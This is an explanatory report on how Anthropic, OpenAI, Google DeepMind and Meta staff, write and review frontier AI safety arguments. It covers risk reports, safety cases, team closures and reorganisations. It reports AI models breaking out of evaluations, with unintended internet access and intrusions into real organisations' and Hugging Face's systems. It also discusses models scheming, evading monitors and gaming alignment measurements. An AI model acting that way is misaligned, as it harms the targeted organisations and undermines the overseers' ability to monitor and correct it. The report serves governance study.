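When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing sabotage reports for future frontier models because it expected the next ones to be close to the research-automation threshold. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, according to SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* (2026). The Stress-Testing team again received the redacted text, and METR (2026) saw a draft of the team's review. Anthropic had shortened the gap between a model's release and its report from about five months to a short time, but readers outside the company still could not examine the argument before the model was on sale.

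These documents were occasional until version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. The company's experts draft the report and collect internal criticism, and both go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. After those two approve the report, they send it with the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

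The passage on internal feedback in the July 2026 version does not mention the Stress-Testing team or require review by people independent of the writers. Anthropic must, however, show the final unredacted report to at least 200 employees. This gives more people a chance to spot errors, but they are not required to look for them.

The first of the new reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. It covered sabotage, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, and assessed the company's activities as a whole rather than a single model. Its section on sabotage examined eight routes to harm but left out the leaks that had been hardest to rule out in 2025. The first general claim in the 2025 argument was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks. By February 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many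 tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Anthropic still cited limits on the model's abilities, but relied more on past experience, tests of the model's goals, and reasons to think the model could not have misled the testers.

The company's rating of this risk has risen since then:

| Date | Document | Coverage | Rating for sabotage or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage risk report | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
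| 11 February 2026 | Sabotage risk report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| February 2026 | First regular risk report | All models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Alignment risk update | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Second regular risk report | All models, including the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Between the regular reports, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered one model. The August rating followed recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which was more capable than its best public model.

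The August report also disclosed a gap in the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic had listed these filters among its protections in the February report, so that report was already wrong about contractor traffic when the company published it. A review of documents alone could easily have missed the error.

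Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read all 186 pages, praised Anthropic for disclosing so much but found parts of its argument unpersuasive. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he objected that ruling out eight listed dangers is little reassurance if the company designed its defences with the same list in mind. He also doubted that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. During Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real organisations' systems in three incidents, and nobody at the company noticed until a later review of the records.

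Anthropic included a review by Claude in the August report. Claude raised a concern, shared by Mowshowitz, that a company that knows how it will measure alignment may end up training its models to do well on those measurements. An AI reviewer can read a long document quickly and find real faults, but Claude was also one of the systems under assessment. Its comments cannot replace those of an independent person, and they make it harder to estimate assurance capacity by counting staff.

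### The August reassignment

The undetected evaluation incidents also prompted a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, which noted that the earliest had happened in April 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The company started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have found the incidents.

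In August Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and on 31 August it described its wider alignment and security efforts in a public post. The transfer was large compared with the six people it had named as writers and internal reviewers of the pilot report. But security engineers protect and contain models, reliability engineers keep services running, and privacy engineers protect personal data. All of this is first-line work, and some of it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The move may have improved the safeguards that future risk reports describe without adding anyone to write those reports or check them for faults.

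## Who writes and reviews safety arguments at OpenAI?

In 2023 OpenAI set up the Preparedness team to find out whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. The team reported to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff that recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. Over the next three years OpenAI changed the documents behind its release decisions, replaced the team's leader several times and closed three other teams that worked on long-term safety. OpenAI then dissolved the Preparedness team as well, according to a press report that the company disputes.

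### The Scorecard

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) described the team's duties in the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The team had to design and run evaluations in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy (which covered a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without help). It rated the risk in each area as low, medium, high, or critical and recorded the ratings on a Scorecard.

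Every area had two ratings. For the first, the team looked for the worst case by testing the model without safeguards, including versions that staff had trained for the misuse in question. For the second, it ran the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower. The Scorecard was therefore a very short safety argument, in which test results supported a rating and OpenAI used the rating to decide whether it could release the model.

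The second rating had a weakness, because a model that refuses dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous skills even if a determined user could easily get past the refusals. In 2025 OpenAI called this method "flawed" and began to assess each safeguard separately.

The team also had to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. In it, the team would summarise the latest evidence, forecast how the risks might grow and recommend protective measures, after consulting other teams such as Safety Systems, Security and Superalignment. To change the framework, the team had to write a case that included the evidence against the change. The advisory group assessed the case, and its chair passed it to the leadership with proposed next steps.

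One team ran the tests, wrote the reports and suggested changes to the risk levels used to interpret the results. OpenAI relied on the advisory group to check this work, and on outside auditors who would reproduce the results or review the methods. It did not create an equivalent of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team.

### Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the Scorecard with a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI noted that the two reports resembled the ones Anthropic had adopted. The new framework tracked three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) and had two thresholds, High and Critical.

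According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by human experts. OpenAI adopted automated tests because it was releasing improved models more often, so it now uses the slower deep dives partly to check whether the automated tests measure the right things.

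Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safeguards Report must list the ways harm could happen, match each one to a protection, give evidence of how well the protection works, estimate the remaining risk, and note any limitations. After reading it, the advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

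The framework includes examples of the claims a Safeguards Report might make. Suppose a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, which is the High threshold for biology. The writers might argue that such a person could not get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors would catch them before they did serious harm, or that only trustworthy people could use the model at all. Each claim needs its own evidence:

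| Claim | Possible safeguard | Evidence a reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot extract the dangerous help | Training the model to refuse, or removing the relevant knowledge | How much effort expert attackers needed to succeed; results of public contests to break the safeguards |
| Monitors will stop dangerous use in time | Automated detection, followed by human review and account bans | How often the monitors missed planted attacks; how quickly staff responded |
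| Only trusted people have access | Identity checks and limits on who can use the model | Signs of abuse as the company gradually admitted more users |

This is close to a safety case. It has arguments, evidence and a defined scope, three of the four parts that Buhl and colleagues distinguish. The fourth, the objective, is vaguer. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but sets no numerical limit on the acceptable likelihood of such harm, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the company had reduced the risk enough.

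OpenAI also expected to reuse most safeguards, which meant many releases would need few new ones and little new stress-testing. When safeguards are reused, the reviewer has to judge whether evidence about an older model still applies to the later one.

The 2025 framework is much more specific than its predecessor about what a safety argument should contain, but less specific about who produces it. It does not name the Preparedness team. OpenAI wrote that "our team" develops the evaluations and that "we" compile the reports. The new version also omits the monthly report to the board and replaces the promise of outside audits with a promise to work with outside testers when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

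In May 2026, OpenAI added a different kind of document, the Frontier Governance Framework. In a post introducing it, OpenAI (2026) said that it explained how existing safety practices fitted California's law and the EU code of practice, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, for the risk of a model evading oversight, some that it uses only in-house. It is unclear which department wrote the document, though compliance staff could write much of such a document from descriptions of work that others do.

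### The teams that closed

While OpenAI was developing this reporting system, it closed three other teams. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian news report, lists them alongside the reported end of Preparedness. Most of them had little to do with release decisions:

| Team | Main work | End |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on how to control AI far more capable than people | May 2024 |
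| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether the company and society were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of work | October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Evaluations and reports on catastrophic risk | July 2026, according to a report that OpenAI disputes |

The closure of the Superalignment team was the most serious loss of research capacity. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and dissolved it after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other. Leike said publicly that safety culture had taken second place to attractive products. The 2023 framework had listed Superalignment among the teams Preparedness should consult about safeguards, so its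 closure removed a source of advice for the reports but not the people responsible for writing them.

The AGI Readiness team broke up when its leader, Miles Brundage, left the company, and its members moved to other teams. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. By August 2026 he had left too, according to a *Financial Times* report that ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) summarises. A list of dissolved teams tends to exaggerate the fall in headcount, because staff don't always leave when their team closes.

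Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there. This was his estimate and did not come from company records. He presumably relied on former colleagues or public announcements for departures after his own.

His total depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. A broader definition, such as one that included engineers who build filters, would have given a larger starting number and probably a smaller proportion of losses. The estimate also doesn't cover how many of the 30 wrote or checked safety arguments, and it leaves out anyone the company hired later. It is reasonable evidence that OpenAI lost much of its long-term safety expertise in 2024, but weak evidence about the size of its assurance staff.

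### The Head of Preparedness

Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first to lead Preparedness. In July 2024, about seven months after publishing the first framework, OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* recounts the move and how other researchers in the team left soon afterwards. Two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over. Weng left the company in November 2024, and by July 2025 Candela had moved to run recruiting.

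OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness in December 2025, with a base salary of up to $555,000. In February 2026 Sam Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, Bloomberg). By then the new system of Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports had been in force for ten months, and the Preparedness team seems to have lacked a permanent head for at least half of that time. It is unclear who directed the work in the meantime.

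Scandinaro had spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff and, before that, nearly three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic training data. Altman said the two would work together on changes "across our entire company". The duties in the advert included ensuring that OpenAI develops and releases its systems safely, which is very broad given that his team wrote reports and other people made the decisions.

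The salary, which drew a lot of press attention, mainly shows that OpenAI considered the job senior and the candidates scarce. Better evidence that the team was growing came a month later, in March 2026, when Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* reported that Preparedness was hiring researchers and a threat modeller. Threat modellers work out how someone could use a model to cause harm, and they supply the first part of a Safeguards Report, the list of ways harm could happen. Advertising a job doesn't prove that the company filled it, and the team's size at any date between 2023 and 2026 is unknown.

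### The 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026 OpenAI changed who its safety staff report to. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told colleagues he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), based on a *Wired* report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

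Chen's reason is good because staff who work beside the researchers can influence a model while the company is still making it, which addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint about timing. But the same executive is now responsible for both producing and judging models. In the Three Lines Model, this moves the safety teams towards the first line and makes it more important that someone outside that chain of command checks their work.

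A month later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026) repeated this in *OpenAI preparedness team*, for the news site The Next Web, and added that nobody seemed to have lost their job. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

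The two accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which different people lead different subjects under the head of safety, but they disagree on whether this still counts as a team. The practical question is who considers risks that span subjects. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model with strong hacking skills that can work for long periods without direction might disable the company's monitoring, leaving OpenAI unable to track the other risks. In 2023 a single team was responsible for noticing such connections. Since July 2026 that responsibility seems to fall on Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, and both have many other duties.

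Scandinaro stayed at the company. Adnkronos reported that he would now focus on the consequences of AI systems that can improve themselves, one of the three subjects OpenAI had listed. It is unclear whether he is still Head of Preparedness, or whether anyone is. By late September the *Wall Street Journal* was calling Jain head of safety systems, without "interim", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

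### People who left in autumn 2026

David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises the essay he published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He thought AI companies were not careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He also thought AI developers should have backup systems, as nuclear plants and busy airports do, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI said it continued to strengthen its safety practices.

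These launch reports were probably the system cards OpenAI publishes with its models. If so, Robinson is one of the few people outsiders can connect with writing its safety documents. The writer of a system card needs a complete account of what was tested and how. Someone who has done this 12 times knows which teams hold the evidence and where the account usually lacks detail, which a successor would need time to learn.

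In the same period OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. According to Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that their safety concerns were the reason. The researchers accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety.

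Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when it investigated how the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. He said managers told him, only verbally, that they were dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said managers told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked company secrets, which he denied, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

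None of the three is known to have written a safety case, but their work mattered to such arguments. Korbak and Balesni both worked on preserving OpenAI's ability to monitor what its models are thinking and doing, and any claim that the company could catch a misbehaving model relies heavily on monitoring. Wang said the dismissals warned remaining staff that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups. If colleagues believe her, reviewers will hear fewer objections, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

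### Who drafts the safety cases?

In late September 2026, OpenAI began to use the term "safety case" for its own training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It said it was working towards full safety cases and was still writing a framework for them. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

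The documents exist in some form. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that month and promised one of them, Transluce, access to safety case documentation. It is less clear who writes the documents. It could be the research teams that run the training, the Safety Systems staff under Jain, or a new team.

The best evidence that research teams write the safety cases is in OpenAI's September guidelines. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the research heads and vice presidents in charge of a training run should be accountable for its safety case, and that the company should consider this in their performance reviews. OpenAI wanted this to make training teams pursue safety work themselves. This evidence is indirect, because an executive can be accountable for a safety case that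 somebody else wrote.

Safety Systems has most of the relevant knowledge, since the leaders for the three tracked risks report to Jain. She also told the *Wall Street Journal* how a model that OpenAI decided not to release had done in alignment tests, so her staff evidently see that evidence. Under the guidelines, however, the head of safety is one of the senior people who review the safety case and can veto the run, so she would be reviewing her own department's work if her staff wrote it. This is a reason to expect the research teams to write the safety case, though companies often tolerate such overlaps when few people have the necessary skills.

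There is no public sign that OpenAI has created a new team dedicated to safety cases. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies seldom announce small teams, and Anthropic needed only a handful of named writers for its pilot report. Most likely, the researchers running a training run draft its safety case with test results from Safety Systems. This is an inference from who is accountable and who holds the evidence, and the framework OpenAI is still writing could assign the work differently.

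OpenAI's wording also leaves open whether the Safety Advisory Group sees every safety case in the new process or only those that someone chooses to send it. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews the Capabilities Report for every covered model. In November, OpenAI wrote that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release, but that the conclusions "may be reviewed" with the group.

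## Who writes and reviews safety arguments at Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind made safety cases part of its release rules in February 2025, more than a year and a half before OpenAI began using the term for its training runs. It is harder to find out who writes and approves the arguments, because the staff involved work in several parts of a very large company.

### The AGI Safety and Alignment Team

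Most of the visible work comes from the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described it as the laboratory's main team for technical work on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future. The team was divided into AGI Alignment, which researched subjects such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and Frontier Safety, which worked on the company's frontier safety framework and tested for dangerous capabilities.

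Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team in August 2024, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was its executive sponsor. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in less than two years. When a reader asked how large it was, one of the writers replied in the comments that anything from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. The growth rates are based on one "arbitrary" way of deciding who to count, though the writer expected other ways to give similar results.

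By July 2026, Shah led the team and its work fell into seven areas, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). Deep Alignment, one of the newer areas, works with Gemini's training staff to get safety methods into the finished product. Another group works with Google's security teams to build systems that monitor the AI agents Google employees use. Frontier Safety, which was half of the team in 2024, is now one of the seven areas. Much of its work used to happen inside the team but is now "spread across a huge number of teams across Google".

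The team still conducts risk assessments with these other groups. Shah and Farquhar give the report on Gemini 3 Pro as an example. Their own team supplied tests of whether the model could evade oversight, and research on how well people can follow its written reasoning. Partner teams had developed the methods for assessing harmful manipulation and cyberattacks. Whoever wrote the overall argument therefore had to assemble evidence from several teams.

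Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an outside directory of AI safety research, divides the frontier work more finely, into groups for risk assessment, safeguards against misuse, and loss of control. The risk assessment group covers evaluations, threat models and the framework itself. If the list is accurate, people who write safety cases are most likely to be in that group.

The team's latest job advert, *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), invited applications in every area under the general title "member of technical staff". The team planned to hire excellent people first and then adapt itself to them. The advert did not state the number of openings, so outsiders cannot tell how many new employees will assess risk and how many will do research.

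Farquhar and Shah also named "stress testing" as a new area. They mention it together with red teaming, in which staff play the attacker, as part of their plans for controlling models whose reasoning people can no longer read. The term seems to have a narrower meaning at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, whose Alignment Stress-Testing team also attacks the company's written safety arguments. Google DeepMind has not described a team with that job.

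Independent review matters more as the team takes on practical work. Farquhar and Shah expect the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting research into use, and they expect safety to depend on the team's control measures in the near future. Some members will then build safeguards while close colleagues judge whether those safeguards are good enough. In terms of the Three Lines Model, the team belongs partly to the first line and partly to the second, so the independence of the process depends on who reviews the team's conclusions.

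### How the safety case review changed

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, included a safety case in one of four illustrative levels of protection. Staff would use the safety case to set a target for the safeguards, aimed at keeping the number of incidents below a preset limit. The company would release the model only after a red team had shown that the safeguards met the target. The framework did not name a reviewer for the safety case.

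The second version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February, turned this option into a standard process for models that reach a critical level for misuse. Staff develop, test and revise the safeguards and the safety case together. An "appropriate corporate governance body" then decides whether the case is adequate for each critical level the model has reached. After release, staff update the case as they find new attacks or change their view of the threats. At this stage the review was required only for general availability, meaning a public release for production use without significant restrictions, and not for release to selected customers or use inside Google.

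The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September, extended the review to all external releases of such models and to large-scale internal use of models that reach a critical level for speeding up or automating AI research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that using such models widely inside the company can itself be dangerous. Google could continue developing a model without this review.

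Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches a tracked or critical level now needs a residual risk assessment, a judgement of how much risk remains after safeguards. Staff add a safety case only when the model has reached a critical level.

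| Version | What triggers a review | Which uses it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | No general rule; a safety case is one illustrative option | Release, after testing by a red team | Nobody named |
| 2.0, February 2025 | A critical level for misuse | General public release | An "appropriate corporate governance body" |
| 3.0, September 2025 | A critical level | All external release; large-scale internal use at the AI research levels | The "appropriate governance function" |
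| 3.1, April 2026 | A tracked or critical level, with a safety case only for the critical ones | External release; high-risk internal use at the AI research and misalignment levels | The "appropriate governance function" |

The change from "large-scale" to "high-risk" internal use extends review to some uses and may exempt others. Google DeepMind's examples of high-risk use are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. A small group using a model for either purpose now needs approval, even though its use might not have counted as large-scale. A model that thousands of employees use for routine tasks may no longer need a review, because scale alone doesn't trigger one.

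The standard that reviewers apply has become less exact. The first version envisaged a fixed limit on incidents, though it left the number blank. Since September 2025, reviewers have had to decide whether the increase in the likelihood of harm is "acceptable", with no figure attached. For misuse, the writers may also argue that a release adds little danger because equally capable but less well protected rival models are already publicly available. That can be a reasonable argument about a single release, but it also means that weaker safeguards at a competitor can make it easier to write an adequate safety case.

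Many models will never need a safety case. The company sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to give early warning, and a model that crosses one gets a closer assessment and a response plan. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a note by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, records that this model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Reaching that threshold would not by itself require Google to write a safety case.

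None of the four versions of the framework names the people who prepare the safety cases. The first two list the people who worked on the framework itself. Version 2.0 credits five developers, nine leaders and 33 other contributors, including Shah and Kent Walker, the executive responsible for Google's legal and policy work. Google DeepMind dropped the list in September 2025. Frontier Safety staff conduct the risk assessments and helped write the rules, so they probably draft the cases, using evidence from partner teams.

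### An argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

Google DeepMind's best-known safety case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Under version 2.0 of the framework, staff could argue against this danger by showing either that a model was incapable of seriously undermining human control or that an automated monitor would catch it. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the first approach in 2025. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out their argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when Google used it internally.

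The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it could use, such as how people oversee it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If the first step holds, the writers need to show only that the model lacks one ability. They relied on other researchers' published work for situational awareness. For stealth, they compared the model with human employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

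The evidence for the second step came from evaluations on proxy tasks, which stand in for real deception because nobody can safely test it directly. The evaluations are public so that others can run them. The argument has the usual weaknesses of inability arguments, and the link between the proxy tasks and sabotage inside Google also needs justification.

The external reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used this case when deploying Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. The company's framework gives some reason to think it was only research. In 2025 the framework required a safety case review only for models that had reached a critical level, and Phuong and colleagues argued that this model fell short of dangerous ability. In February 2025 the company had also said it expected to adopt safety cases for this kind of risk later.

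Shah and Farquhar report that their team reused the safety case's stealth and situational awareness evaluations for the Gemini 3 Pro report. In version 3.1, these two abilities define a tracked level. A model that reaches it gets periodic risk assessments, which cover high-risk internal use, but it does not need a safety case until it reaches one of the higher levels for AI research. Under the current rules, Google could therefore assess these abilities in a new model without writing another safety case, even though they were the subject of its most detailed published one.

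Phuong also contributed to the first two versions of the framework, so there is some overlap at Google DeepMind between the people who shape the thresholds, those who design the tests and those who write the argument. This is understandable when few people have the skills, and it resembles the arrangement at OpenAI in 2023, when one team did all three.

### Why the work is hard to see from outside

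Once written, a safety argument goes to reviewers elsewhere in the company. Several bodies could be the "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 named three councils that might approve a response plan, but did not specify which would judge a safety case. Google DeepMind (2025) described one of them, the AGI Safety Council, in an April post. Google's *2026负责任AI进展报告* (2026), a Chinese repost of its annual report on responsible AI, mentioned two other bodies.

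| Body | Where it sits | Published role |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind, under Shane Legg | Possible approver of response plans; periodic review of how the company carries out the framework |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Possible approver of response plans |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Google | Possible approver of response plans |
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves model releases |
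| Futures Council | Google's senior management and Alphabet's board | Advises on long-term opportunities and risks |
| Legal, compliance and safety reviews | Google; no team named | Part of the governance structure in version 3.1 |

The Launch Review forum is the most likely judge of a safety case, because it approves releases. Neither its membership nor lawyers' role in its decisions is public. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and notes that it does not identify who can block a deployment. It also notes that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". This is consistent with the spread of work that Shah and Farquhar describe.

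Anthropic and OpenAI sell mainly AI models and services built on them, so most of their lawyers and compliance staff deal with AI in some way. A Google lawyer might review a Gemini launch one week and a change to Search or Android the next. Counting job titles would probably miss that lawyer, while counting Google's whole legal department would give far too high a figure. A fair figure would need full-time equivalents, which Google does not publish for this work.

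Google's documents also make it harder for outsiders to tell the staff who test a safety argument from those who check that it satisfies the law. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a separate framework to meet their legal duties, but the GovAI analyst found no sign that Google DeepMind had done so. The analyst tentatively welcomed this, since one set of rules is simpler than two, but it leaves outsiders with no compliance document to compare with the safety policy.

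Spreading the work out may help, because reviewers in Google's central departments are further from the people who build Gemini than a reviewer inside a smaller company would be, and they can use established security and compliance systems. The risk is that each specialist approves one part of the argument and nobody tests how the parts fit together. Google has not published enough about the reviews to show which happens in practice.

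In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by delaying the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also objected that the "minimal" model card, the company's equivalent of a system card, gave no substantive detail about outside evaluations. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments. Phuong and colleagues had examined the same model for scheming, so readers could study a detailed argument about one possible danger while the lawmakers were still asking for basic facts about the release.

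## What do Meta, xAI and other developers have?

Outside the leading three developers, Meta gives the clearest published account of who is responsible for frontier risk. But neither Meta nor any other company covered here has described a team like Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to attack the company's own safety arguments. This section compares the companies on whether they name an owner of frontier risk, whether a team writes a safety argument, whether a separate team checks it, and whether the company has published either team's work.

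### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best common comparison of these developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published it in July using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Its staff sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains and sent surveys to nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score, with an A worth 4.0.

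| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
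| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The grades are only a rough guide to assurance. Risk governance is one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain and has no published grade of its own. xAI got a D in that domain, slightly better than Alibaba or Z.ai, even though the experts found that it had no defined decision-maker or oversight body. The institute also relied mainly on public documents and could not verify what companies told it, so a company that does good work but doesn't publish it would get a low grade. The evidence sheets given to the experts are more useful here because they record who decides, advises, audits and oversees at each company.

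### Meta

Meta announced the second version of its safety framework on 8 April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing models and reducing their risks. A Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the process and is responsible for risk assessments, reports on each model and updates to the framework. The Chief AI Officer must give the director enough staff, money and computing power, but Meta sets no minimum.

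These two officers also decide whether Meta releases a model, although the framework is inconsistent about whose approval is needed. One passage lets either of them approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Before that, they decide how risky the model is without safeguards, which determines the protections it needs. The research or product teams involved review the assessment of the remaining risk, and a group from several disciplines joins them only "as needed". If the Chief AI Officer also runs model development, as the title suggests, nobody between the director and the board is clearly independent of the people building the models.

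Meta has a team that writes safety arguments. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) lists as its authors Meta's AI Security Team and a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's most capable models. They argued that the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and that several layers of protection reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. Meta gave this as its reason for releasing the model.

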